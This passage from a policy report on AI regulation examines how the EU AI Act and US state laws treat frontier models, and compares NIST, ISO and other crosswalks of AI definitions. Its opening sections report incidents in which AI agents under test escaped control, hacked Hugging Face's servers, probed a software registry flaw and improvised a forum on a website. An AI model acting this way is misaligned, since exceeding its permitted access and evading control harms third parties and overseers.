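The same point may matter for OpenAI. MLex describes the models that attacked Hugging Face as unreleased, but Faegre Drinker calls only the more powerful one unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU, the exemption would not protect OpenAI's tests of that model, and only the other model would raise the harder question. A regulator would also have to work out what each model did.

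Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that judging each incident case by case did not give enough legal certainty. He said the Act needs updating if the exemption is as broad as some lawyers think. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, argued that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for an agent operating in the real world.

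#### The Commission's later questions

The European Commission says it convened its scientific panel of independent experts on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents. Five days later, Virkkunen spoke in Dublin about the requests for information. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, notes that she did not name any companies and that the link to OpenAI and Anthropic came from Euronews. The subjects she listed match those of the August requests, so the October reports may not describe a new round of requests.

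The questions reported in November were clearly about the incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about effects on the EU seems important for the legal dispute, since the anonymous official's argument holds only if an incident affected the EU market.

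#### What could the Commission do?

If the Act does apply, the Commission's strongest measures may not suit an unreleased model, because there is nothing to withdraw if customers never had it. Soares reports that the AI Office can ask a provider to restrict a model on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. Scannell told MLex that the office cannot restrict models and can do no more than impose fines. Soares's account seems more accurate, since it matches what Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, told her.

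Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could instead require measures such as limiting a model's internet access until its developer fixes the safety problems. He also proposed checking whether companies are keeping their commitments under the GPAI Code of Practice. This would work for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have signed the code. According to Tech Policy Press, Meta has not signed, so with Meta the Commission would have to rely on the Act itself.

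#### Would this be a coverage gap?

If a court accepted Scannell's argument, this would be the first coverage gap in EU law with an identifiable victim. Legislators deliberately created the exemption to protect research, but Scannell told Euronews that they "never envisaged" agents escaping from tests. It would be hard to argue that they knowingly left Hugging Face's European customers without the Act's protection.

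Those customers might still have other protections. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the lawsuit completely without merit. Bot Mutiny also cites an Axios report that the US Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Laws like these mostly apply after a break-in, whereas the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the risk beforehand.

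In California, where SB 53 covers internal use, a developer might instead dispute whether an escape was a "critical safety incident". One category of incident under the act is a model deceiving its developer, except in tests designed to provoke deception. That exception would probably not apply to a cybersecurity test, which is meant to provoke hacking. But an agent that escaped through a software flaw may not have deceived anyone, so the category might not cover it.

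### Which incidents are "serious"?

Incident reports provide the clearest evidence that an unclear definition affects what a developer does. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, but not two other incidents described in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* in September 2026.

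| Incident | What happened | Formal report to the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's models hacked the company's servers | Yes |
| RubyGems, an online software registry | Independent researchers say OpenAI's agents looked for ways to exploit a security flaw in May | No |
| A German-language website | OpenAI's agents used it as an improvised discussion forum | No |

A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had sent no formal report on RubyGems. Euractiv and Soares both present this as a failure to do what the Act requires. But Euractiv also notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report, and infers that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly.

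The facts are disputed too. OpenAI says that its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claims. If OpenAI is right, RubyGems was probably not a serious incident under any interpretation, but if the researchers are right, whether it was one depends on the definition.

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. A failed attempt to exploit a flaw might have none of these results, even if it is worrying evidence of what the model will do. The definition also refers to an incident or malfunction of an AI system, although Article 55 gives the reporting duty to providers of models. This mismatch seems unlikely to excuse a developer whose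 agent did the damage, since an agent is a system, but it is another example of the Act mixing models and systems.

Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. This is a more practical concern than the dispute over testing, because regulators need to know about near misses to prevent future break-ins. Researchers, not OpenAI, revealed the RubyGems case about four months after it happened.

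Drawing a firm conclusion about OpenAI's legal reasoning from three incidents would be unfair. The company has since announced an internal framework for reporting such behaviour faster. The Commission could settle much of the uncertainty by publishing examples of incidents it considers serious, as it did for internal use of models.

### When an outside evaluator loses control

The incidents also raise a question about roles. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the examples of lost control that Virkkunen gave the scientific panel included incidents at independent organisations that evaluate models, as well as at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

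An evaluator that tests A's model does not become the model's provider, because it neither developed the model nor put its name on it. It may be the deployer of the agent it builds for the test, but deployers have few duties unless the system is high-risk. A would still have the systemic-risk duties, including reporting, though A might not control the evaluator's computers or know that anything had gone wrong.

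This could become an allocation gap, and the Commission is making it more pressing by asking developers how much access they give outside evaluators. More access is good for safety but puts more tests outside the developer's control. A contract could solve much of the problem by requiring the evaluator to isolate the model and tell A about any escape immediately.

### How much does the lack of a finding mean?

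For the high-risk rules, the absence of known cases means almost nothing, because the rules for recruitment and credit scoring do not apply until December 2027. No regulator could yet have penalised a company like B for mistaking itself for a deployer, or a lender for deciding that its scorecard was not an AI system. Enforcement will also depend on each member state appointing and funding its authorities, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* acknowledges.

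The rules for GPAI models do apply, but four months is a short time to complete a case, so a fine by December would have been surprising. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the regulation on how the Commission evaluates models and runs proceedings that may end in a fine. The regulation came into force only on 10 August 2026, and it lets companies see the file and respond to preliminary findings.

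Some of the Commission's work is also not public. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. If one of these providers changed its position on whether its model was covered, there might be no public record.

The Commission may not even know which companies to ask. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about matters such as compute use. This weakens the evidence, because a developer that underestimated its compute would look the same from outside as one below the threshold.

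Silence does not prove that such developers exist, though, and some may be following the rules. New reporting channels should make it easier to tell. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened one for whistleblowers and another for downstream providers, and a company like B could use the second if A withheld information it needed.

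## What have the published crosswalks mapped, and what do they leave out?

A crosswalk is a table that matches the clauses or terms of one document to those of another. Most published AI crosswalks compare voluntary documents, usually the NIST framework with an ISO standard or another country's guidance, and few cover a statute. The two official lists that compare terms define neither "provider" nor "risk". One software company claims that ISO/IEC 42001 covers 70–80% of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but it has published no count to support the figure.

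### NIST's list

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page collects tables that match its AI Risk Management Framework to other texts. The framework has four functions, divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, so a table can match it broadly or in detail. Organizations that wrote the tables include Microsoft, public bodies in Singapore and Japan, a Korean standards association called TTA, and INCITS, a US committee for information technology standards.

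| Matched with the NIST framework | Author | Date | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, the proposed AI Act and two US government documents | NIST | January 2023 | Words for trustworthiness |
| ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management, final draft (superseded) | NIST | January 2023 | Four functions |
| AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework | NIST | October 2023 | 19 categories |
| ISO/IEC 5338 and 5339 on AI life cycles and applications | INCITS | April 2024 | Diagrams and one table of characteristics |
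| Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, terminology | Japan's AI Safety Institute | April 2024 | Words for trustworthiness |
| Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, concepts | Japan's AI Safety Institute | September 2024 | 39 topics |
| Korea's guidebook on trustworthy AI | TTA | December 2024 | 72 subcategories, in both directions |
| AI Verify again, with NIST's generative AI profile | Singapore's IMDA | May 2025 | Single suggested actions |
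| ISO/IEC 23894, revised table | INCITS | August 2025 | Four functions |
| ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessment | INCITS | August 2025 | 19 categories |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Microsoft | Not given | 72 subcategories |

The list also includes a table from BSA, a software trade group, and a taxonomy of trustworthiness from the University of California, Berkeley. Only the first table above names the AI Act, and none names SB 53 or the GPAI Code of Practice.

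NIST says that listing a crosswalk does not mean it endorses the other document, or that either document fully covers the other. Its staff check that a submission reflects the NIST framework accurately and does not advertise a product. They have no accuracy condition for the other document, so the listing does not confirm that Microsoft's table represents the ISO standard correctly. The other document is also supposed to be free to use online. ISO normally charges for its standards, so NIST seems to apply that condition loosely, and many readers will have to buy the standard to check the ISO matches.

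### Tables that match clauses

Microsoft's table, which NIST hosts, matches each of the 72 subcategories to at least one clause of ISO/IEC 42001 or to the guidance on one of its controls. Some of these clauses are very general, so the coverage may be less complete than it looks. Clause 6.1.2, on AI risk assessment, appears in nine rows.

Microsoft's crosswalk is based on the final draft of the standard and contains some errors. It calls item B.2.2 "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another, and it lists GOVERN 5.2 twice with different matches. An ISO auditor would notice these errors, but a company that copied the table into its compliance software might not.

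INCITS was more willing to leave a row empty. Its *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* lists no match for eight of the 19 categories. These include every category about third parties and the whole MANAGE function. Leaving out MANAGE is reasonable because an impact assessment identifies harms but does not by itself reduce them. If INCITS is right, Company B, whose recruitment tool runs on Developer A's model, could complete an ISO/IEC 42005 assessment and still lack a process for managing the risks that come with that model. The heading of the ISO column refers to a draft, although ISO had published the final standard three months before the table appeared on NIST's list.

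The table for ISO/IEC 23894 is much coarser because it has only one row for each function. For MAP, for example, INCITS lists clauses on defining scope, identifying risk sources, estimating likelihood and reporting, but does not show which subcategory each clause corresponds to. The 2025 revision, also on NIST's site, added some clauses that NIST's *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894* (2023) had left out, such as the one on evaluating risks after analysing them.

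In the revision, INCITS also says that the ISO clause on "communication and consultation" has no equivalent in the NIST framework. That judgement is surprising and debatable, because GOVERN 5 is about engaging with the people involved in or affected by an AI system, and INCITS itself matched a similar ISO clause to GOVERN.

Blanks in a crosswalk are also easy to misread. In its comparison with ISO/IEC 5339, which NIST also lists, INCITS found no counterpart for NIST's "safe" and "privacy-enhanced". But the comparison covers only the ISO document's section on trustworthiness, so these blanks do not show that the rest of the document ignores safety. INCITS also found three ISO characteristics with no counterpart in NIST's list: controllability, predictability and dependability.

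Singapore's two tables show how much a crosswalk's results depend on its level of detail. NIST (2023) matched whole categories to ranges of checks in AI Verify so wide that almost any category would match something. For example, it matched GOVERN 4, on an organisation's culture, to every fairness check from 7.1 to 7.9.

The second table, which NIST (2025) published with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), goes through the generative AI profile one suggested action at a time. It is far more precise, but one check (Accountability 9.10.1) appears beside 19 actions, so a company that passes it could not assume it had dealt with all 19. Its introduction explains that "risk" in the profile covers benefits as well as harms, but Microsoft and INCITS give no such explanation.

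The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law used NIST's four functions to compare ISO/IEC 42001 and AI Verify with broader policy texts, including the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement by governments on AI safety. This comparison also covers mainly voluntary documents.

### One row in detail

Under GOVERN 1.3 of the NIST framework, an organisation should have processes for deciding how much risk management it needs, based on its risk tolerance (the amount of risk it is willing to accept). Microsoft matches this subcategory to clauses 6.1.1 (general), 6.1.2 (AI risk assessment) and 6.1.3 (AI risk treatment) of ISO/IEC 42001. Other authors match it quite differently.

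| Crosswalk | What its author put beside GOVERN 1.3 |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (Microsoft) | Clauses 6.1.1, 6.1.2 and 6.1.3 |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (INCITS) | Ten clauses for the whole GOVERN function |
| ISO/IEC 42005 (INCITS) | Three clauses for the whole of GOVERN 1 |
| AI Verify, 2023 | Checks under nine headings for the whole of GOVERN 1 |
| AI Verify, 2025 | One to three checks for each of seven suggested actions |
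| Korea's guidebook | "No equivalent item" |
| Japan's guidelines, concepts | One section of an appendix, under "risk tolerance", with "No differences noted" |

#### What the match means

A company would probably take Microsoft's row to mean that following the three ISO clauses achieves GOVERN 1.3. But the table has no column for how closely they match, so Microsoft may have meant only that the clauses and GOVERN 1.3 deal with the same subject.

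Suppose B follows all three ISO clauses by setting criteria for acceptable risk, assessing its AI risks and deciding how to treat them. B could do this equally thoroughly for its recruitment tool and for a program that summarises its staff meetings. It would then have met the ISO clauses without deciding how much risk management each system needs, which is the purpose of GOVERN 1.3. Even so, B would be close to meeting GOVERN 1.3.

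The reverse match is much weaker. Suppose B instead adopts a simple rule that any system affecting people's jobs gets a full assessment and everything else gets a one-page check. The rule addresses GOVERN 1.3 well, but B has not assessed or treated any risks, so it has done almost nothing under clauses 6.1.2 and 6.1.3. An auditor would also expect a Statement of Applicability, which records which of ISO/IEC 42001's controls a company applies and why. Dhiman lists this document among the evidence for the standard, and GOVERN 1.3 has no similar requirement.

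#### What a reader cannot see about "risk"

The word "risk" appears in both columns, with no note that ISO and NIST define it differently. In ISO's general vocabulary, risk depends on an organisation's objectives. If B's main objective is to keep its clients, wrongly rejecting some older applicants might count as a small risk, because rejected applicants are not clients. NIST would count the harm to the applicants.

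The impact assessment in clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 partly reconciles the two meanings of "risk", more than any other clause does. Microsoft cites the clause in four rows of its crosswalk, but not in the row for GOVERN 1.3.

The difference does limited harm between these two documents, because both are voluntary and let the organisation decide how much risk to accept. It would matter more if a company used the row as evidence under the AI Act, because Article 9 does not leave that decision entirely to the provider.

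#### Matching in both directions

Two different relations can lie behind a match. Write R(x) for the set of things that requirement x obliges a company to do. Then

- x overlaps y if R(x) and R(y) have at least one thing in common
- x covers y if R(x) contains everything in R(y).

Overlap works in both directions but proves little. Coverage is what a company wants to know, and it can hold in one direction only.

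TTA, the Telecommunications Technology Association, dealt with this by publishing two tables in its *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2024). The first starts from the 67 questions in TTA's own guidebook and the second from NIST's subcategories. TTA found no NIST equivalent for four of its questions, including one about bias caused by a system's user interface. It also found no guidebook equivalent for four of the 19 GOVERN subcategories: GOVERN 1.3 and those on keeping an inventory of AI systems, retiring systems safely and encouraging a safety-first culture.

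TTA also put an asterisk on matches that hold in only one direction. For example, one guidebook question is whether a developer has a process for notifying people of ethical problems such as discrimination. TTA matches this to GOVERN 5.2, which covers regularly building feedback into a system's design. A notification process is only a small part of doing that, so TTA left the match out of the second table. Microsoft and INCITS published their tables in one direction only, and adding the reverse would improve them with fairly little work.

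### Tables that match words

Some crosswalks compare vocabulary instead of requirements. The simplest, a NIST draft from January 2023, lists NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI beside similar words from other texts. For instance, it lists "robustness", "validation" and "accuracy" from the proposed AI Act next to "valid and reliable". NIST did not compare what the words mean, and EU legislators changed the proposal before adopting it, so the table is of little use for compliance today.

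#### Japan and NIST

The April 2024 table, NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, goes further by setting definitions side by side. It covers the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in the NIST framework and the nearest terms in Japan's AI Guidelines for Business.

| Term | NIST framework | Japan's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Results are close to the true values | The AI works satisfactorily for its requirements |
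| Robustness | A system keeps performing in varied circumstances | Much the same, and it avoids significantly wrong decisions |
| Safety | A system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Companies should not harm the lives, bodies or property of those involved |
| Accountability | No definition given | Companies take practical and legal responsibility for AI |
| Validation, explainability, interpretability, privacy | Defined | No definition |

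NIST and Japan do not always define their shared terms the same way. NIST's "safe" describes a system, while Japan's "safety" describes how companies should behave. The table also lists four terms that only Japan defines: "human-centric", "education/literacy", "ensuring fair competition" and "innovation".

There are no entries for "AI system", "risk" or "provider". The omission of "provider" matters because Japan's guidelines treat AI developers, AI providers and AI business users as separate groups, whereas under the AI Act the provider is usually the developer.

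Japan's AI Safety Institute and NIST compared concepts in a second table, *Crosswalk 2*, in September 2024. It covers 39 topics and notes a difference for only six, including red teaming and the monitoring of pre-trained models. It marks the other 33 "No differences noted", although a footnote explains that this does not imply there are none.

The two tables are hard to reconcile. The first lists no Japanese definition of privacy or explainability, while the second lists no differences on either. Both can be true if the Japanese guidelines give similar advice without defining the terms, but neither table is enough by itself.

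Japan has changed its guidelines since both tables came out. It released version 1.1 in March 2025, according to a timeline by the US think tank CSIS (2025). NIST's list has entries from as late as August 2025 but no updated table for Japan.

#### The EU and the United States

The EU and the United States tried to agree on definitions through their Trade and Technology Council, a forum for cooperation on technology policy. The first edition of the council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* came out on 31 May 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert. For most of its 65 terms, experts took an EU definition and an American one, then chose between them or combined them. The agreed terms include "machine learning", "data poisoning", "chatbot" and "traceability".

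An annex lists 41 "pending" terms that the experts did not define. Among them are:

- artificial intelligence and foundation models
- provider, developer, operator, user and deployment
- risk, harm and incident
- substantial modification.

The experts left these out because they did not want to interfere while legislators were still defining them. They also said they were not aiming for complete harmonisation, since the two legal systems may need different definitions. Both reasons are sensible, but as a result the list covers the technical vocabulary and omits nearly all the words that determine who has a legal duty.

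The experts then invited comments, received 34 contributions and set aside any that concerned pending terms. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence Second Edition* added 13 terms and amended 24. Four of the additions correspond to terms on the pending list: "AI system" (in the OECD's 2023 wording), "training data", "deep fake" and the life cycle of an AI system. That left 37 pending terms without an agreed definition, including "provider" and "risk".

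Nobody had commented on 24 of the original terms, which the experts took as a sign of emerging consensus. With so few contributions, the lack of comments could equally mean that nobody cared much about those terms.

Agreeing on a definition did not guarantee that the EU or the United States would use it in law. The second edition of their shared terminology defines accuracy as the closeness of estimates to the true values, but the European Commission's later request for AI Act standards used the word for a system's ability to perform its intended task. Japan's definition is closer to the Commission's than the EU-US definition is.

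The list does not seem to have changed since. The European Commission's page for the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* offers the second edition, and neither side appears to have announced a third.

### Mappings that reach a statute

#### The annex to EN 18286

EN 18286, the European quality management standard, has one annex that matches its clauses to ISO/IEC 42001 and another, Annex ZA, that matches them to the AI Act. Only Annex ZA matters for the presumption of conformity.

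The ISO annex can help B to reuse its existing procedures. The risk is that someone will join the two annexes together and conclude that an ISO clause satisfies an article of the Act. This does not follow. Take three invented requirements:

- an ISO clause requires a company to assign roles and keep records
- a European clause requires it to keep records and run tests
- a legal article requires it to run tests and report incidents.

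Most crosswalks do not specify whether a match means that one clause covers another or only overlaps it. The difference matters when readers chain matches together. If an ISO clause covers a European clause, and the European clause covers an article of law, then the ISO clause covers the article. If each pair only overlaps, the ISO clause and the article may have nothing in common.

The row examined above has the same problem. Microsoft's table maps GOVERN 1.3 to clause 6.1 of ISO/IEC 42001, and a vendor's table maps clause 6.1 to Article 9. A company that follows both might believe that having a policy on risk tolerance goes a long way towards meeting Article 9, though the company would not have reduced any risk to job applicants.

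#### Asking whether a standard is suitable

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research body, also examined ISO's standards, but its objections, described earlier, concerned their overall suitability for the AI Act rather than particular clauses.

This approach is less convenient for companies because it does not produce a checklist. But it can reveal a problem that affects every row of a table and is easy to miss when comparing clauses one by one, such as a document containing only guidance.

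#### Dhiman's taxonomy

Dhiman tries to combine the two approaches. He argues that ordinary crosswalks imply that ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the AI Act are largely interchangeable once aligned, and that they obscure differences in legal status, in what each document governs and in what it means by risk.

His taxonomy therefore has two parts. The first compares the documents on five layers: purpose, subject, risk, controls and evidence. The second sorts their contents into eight domains, such as data governance, human oversight and monitoring after release. A company keeps one library of controls and links each control to the article, subcategory and clause it addresses, and to the documents that show it is in place.

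One of his examples is a hospital system that decides which scans a radiologist should see first. The company does one risk exercise and uses the results for Article 9, NIST's MAP and MEASURE functions, and an ISO impact assessment.

The five layers are an improvement because they make a reader look at the meaning of "risk" before comparing controls. The eight domains have the familiar weakness. The risk assessment domain again puts Article 9 in the same row as clause 6.1, so someone who used only that table would have an ordinary crosswalk. Dhiman has not yet measured how much duplicated work his method saves, but he proposes doing so on a set of real systems.

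The taxonomy helps B more than Developer A. Dhiman groups duties for GPAI models with supply chains and third parties in a single domain. The ISO entry for that domain is the standard's supplier controls, which have little to do with A's main duties, such as testing its model for systemic risks.

#### A row for frontier developers

A would benefit more from a crosswalk between the GPAI Code of Practice and SB 53. The table below shows what a row on cyberattacks might look like.

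| | GPAI Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer assesses | Whether the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | Whether the model could carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight |
| Size of harm | No fixed number | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Models covered | Those with systemic risk, normally above 10^25 FLOP | Those above 10^26 operations |
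| A's released model (6×10^25) | Covered, if A has signed | Not covered |

A shorter table that only paired the Code and SB 53 under "cyber risk" would be right about the subject, but A could wrongly conclude from it that one assessment always serves both. Suppose a criminal directs the model step by step through an attack on a bank. The Code requires A to consider this risk, but it is probably not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because a person is in control throughout. An assessment written for California might therefore leave out the most likely kind of attack.

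Reusing work in the other direction is safer. If A assessed cyber risk thoroughly for the Code, it could probably reuse most of that work in California for any model above the state's threshold, after checking it against the state's figures for deaths and damage.

### Does ISO/IEC 42001 cover 70–80% of the AI Act?

Braidwood claims in *ISO 42001 vs EU AI Act* that ISO/IEC 42001 provides "approximately 70-80% coverage" of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 9 to 15. He is the chief executive of GLACIS, which sells compliance software, and updated the page in June 2026.

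Braidwood gives no calculation or source for the figure. His page has five general references, such as the text of the standard and the Act, but he does not connect the percentage to any of them. He does compare six articles.

| Article of the AI Act | Subject | Braidwood's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | High |
| 10 | Data governance | High |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Partial |
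| 12 | Logging | Partial |
| 13 | Transparency | High |
| 14 | Human oversight | High |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Not compared |

These ratings can produce very different percentages, depending on how one counts.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count only "high" ratings, for the six articles compared | 4 ÷ 6 | 67% |
| Count each "partial" as half, for the same six | 5 ÷ 6 | 83% |
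| Count each "partial" as half, and include Article 15 as zero | 5 ÷ 7 | 71% |
| Also include three duties that Braidwood lists as missing from the standard | 5 ÷ 10 | 50% |

The three extra duties are conformity assessment, registration in the EU database and monitoring after the system goes on the market. One method gives a figure between 70% and 80%, but nothing suggests that Braidwood used it, and there is no good reason to prefer it. Articles are also a poor unit for counting because some contain many more requirements than others.

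Some of the ratings are doubtful too. Braidwood rates risk management as a strong match, noting only that companies must add health, safety and fundamental rights to their assessments. The Act exists to protect those interests, and the Commission has already objected to how ISO/IEC 42001 defines "risk". For data governance, Braidwood cites clause 6.2 of the standard along with Annex B. Microsoft's table titles clause 6.2 "AI objectives and planning to achieve them" and lists the guidance on data under section B.7.

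Braidwood's company, GLACIS, also has an interest in the result, because it sells automatic logging, which he identifies as typically the largest gap between ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act. He may still be right about logging, since ISO/IEC 42001 lets organisations choose how to monitor their systems, while the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Braidwood's *NIST AI RMF vs EU AI Act* gives a similar figure, 60–70%, for organisations that already use the NIST framework.

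Braidwood states clearly that an ISO certificate does not satisfy the Act, and he lists much of what a certified company still has to do. That list is more useful to B than the percentage, because B has to meet every requirement that applies to its tool. Meeting most of them would not excuse B if a regulator found no automatic logs.

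## Would common definitions close the gaps?

Common definitions would save companies some duplicated work but close few of the gaps. Most gaps come from thresholds, exemptions and duties, which common definitions would not change. New York's frontier law now uses California's definitions almost word for word, so neither law covers a small model distilled from a frontier one. Regulating companies instead of models would cover more in-house models, and letting regulators change thresholds could help with models that fall just below them.

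### What legislators changed in 2025 and 2026

The Digital Omnibus changed few of the AI Act's definitions. The Future of Life Institute's copy shows that Parliament and the Council rewrote "safety component" and added definitions of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-cap enterprises, companies that have outgrown SME status. They did not change "AI system", "provider", "deployer", "risk", "general-purpose AI model" or "placing on the market", so the disputes over logistic regression, in-house models and escaped agents remain open.

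Both size definitions refer to existing Commission recommendations, so a company that knows its size category for other EU purposes can reuse it. Shared vocabulary works well here because company size means much the same thing in every law that uses it.

New York went much further towards common definitions. Its original law counted a company as a "large developer" if it had spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley. The March 2026 amendment replaced this with California's test of $500 million in revenue and made the changes to "frontier model" and "catastrophic risk" described earlier.

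The two states still impose different duties. Only New York makes large developers file a disclosure statement at least every two years and pay towards the regulator's costs. Its regulator can consider adding reporting requirements. New York exempts accredited universities in the state that do academic research, and it dropped the special whistleblower protections that California has. Developer A can use the same definitions in both states but needs a separate compliance checklist for each.

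Colorado moved away from the EU's vocabulary when its new act replaced "high-risk" AI systems with "automated decision making technology". If Employer C hires in Colorado, Company B's recruitment tool probably falls under both the AI Act and the new Colorado act, but only the AI Act still uses "high-risk" as a legal category.

### Federal plans to override state laws

A federal law could give the United States one set of definitions by overriding the states' own. President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation before New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. In March 2026, the White House urged Congress to override state AI laws.

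In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft AI bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. The bill would also bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

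In September, senators were drafting a stronger bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). None of these proposals had become law by then, so the state laws remained in force.

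Pre-emption could open a gap even if the federal definitions matched California's. If a pre-empting federal law required disclosures only about released models, A would no longer have to send California its summaries of risks from internal use, and nothing would replace them. Colorado's act would probably survive the House draft, because it regulates how companies use AI in decisions, not how they develop models.

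### The case for one definition and the case for several

Differing definitions cost money, but nobody seems to have measured how much. Dhiman argues that organisations tend to run separate programmes for certification, internal risk management and legal compliance, with duplicated controls and "avoidable cost", though he gives no figure. Much of that cost would probably remain if the definitions matched, because the documents would still require different evidence.

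Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that states with similar compute thresholds may count compute differently, so one state's law could cover a model that another's does not. Frontier developers would then have a reason to keep their models just under a threshold, and regulators would have to spend time auditing their training records.

One argument against common definitions is that laws and standards have different purposes. ISO/IEC 42001 can define "AI system" broadly, since a company that manages a simple rule engine too carefully harms nobody. A statute backed by fines needs a narrower definition. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado makes a similar point about frontier laws and discrimination laws, which she wants to keep separate, with cross-references where they help.

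A shared definition also puts the same loophole in every law that uses it. Neither California's law nor New York's covers the small model that A distilled from its strongest one. The House draft would not close this loophole if its definition matches California's, as Maldonado reports of the bipartisan draft she calls the Great American AI Act.

It seems best for laws to share definitions where they address the same question, as California's and New York's do on compute, and to keep separate definitions elsewhere. States could agree on how to count synthetic data without agreeing on how to define a dangerous model.

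### Five proposals and two models

The table tests five proposals on A's in-house model, which took 2×10^26 FLOP to train, and on a modified version of it. In the second test, A eventually releases the model and B uses 2.5×10^25 FLOP to fine-tune it. That is too little to make B a model provider under the EU's one-third rule of thumb or a frontier developer in California.

| Proposal | A's in-house model | B's fine-tuned version | Gap it could narrow |
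|---|---|---|---|
| One vocabulary based on the OECD's | No change | No change | Evidence |
| Recognition of compliance elsewhere | Less duplicated paperwork | No change | Evidence |
| Regulating the company | Covered if A spends enough on AI | Missed, unless B is a very large spender | Coverage |
| A harmonised standard for GPAI models | Easier proof, if the Act covers the model | No change | Evidence |
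| Thresholds that regulators can update | No change | Covered if the regulator lowers the line for modifiers | Coverage |

#### One vocabulary

The OECD has worked towards a shared vocabulary for years, and its definition of an AI system has already spread to most of the texts. The definition can also cover new technology. Nannini and colleagues report that in February 2026 the OECD mapped the features of AI agents onto it, so that legislators need not write a new one for agents. EU legislators chose technology-neutral wording for the same reason.

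The OECD's definition of an AI system does not include the terms that determine who owes a duty. Whether the AI Act covers A's in-house model depends on the phrase "placing on the market", and B falls outside the rules because of two numbers. A common definition would let a lender draw up one list of AI systems for Europe and Texas, but only if the Commission also dropped the exclusions in its guidelines.

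#### Recognition across borders

Regulators could instead keep their own definitions and accept compliance with another regime as proof of compliance with theirs. EU legislators did this within EU law in the Omnibus, so a high-risk system that meets certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act now counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. By August 2027 the Commission must also identify products for which it can relax some AI Act duties because other EU product laws protect people at least as well.

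Neither rule requires the two laws to use the same words, because legislators compare the protection each law gives. The frontier laws in California and New York apply the same idea to federal incident reports. If it also applied between the EU and California, A could send both of them one assessment of its in-house model.

But recognition works only where both regimes cover the same model and the same risk. A's Californian framework does not have to cover its public model or the risk of harmful manipulation, so the EU could accept it as only part of A's proof. Recognition also does not help a company like B that neither regime covers.

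#### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan want frontier laws to apply to large AI developers, whatever models they build. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only work aimed at broadly capable models counts. They offer the figure as an illustration and say that legislators could use compute spending instead.

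The law would no longer need to define a "new" model. A covered developer would report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or deploying. It would also report major decisions in between. A's in-house model would be covered without any argument about the market, and its distilled model would be covered too. A would no longer have to decide whether its ninth small update needed a report.

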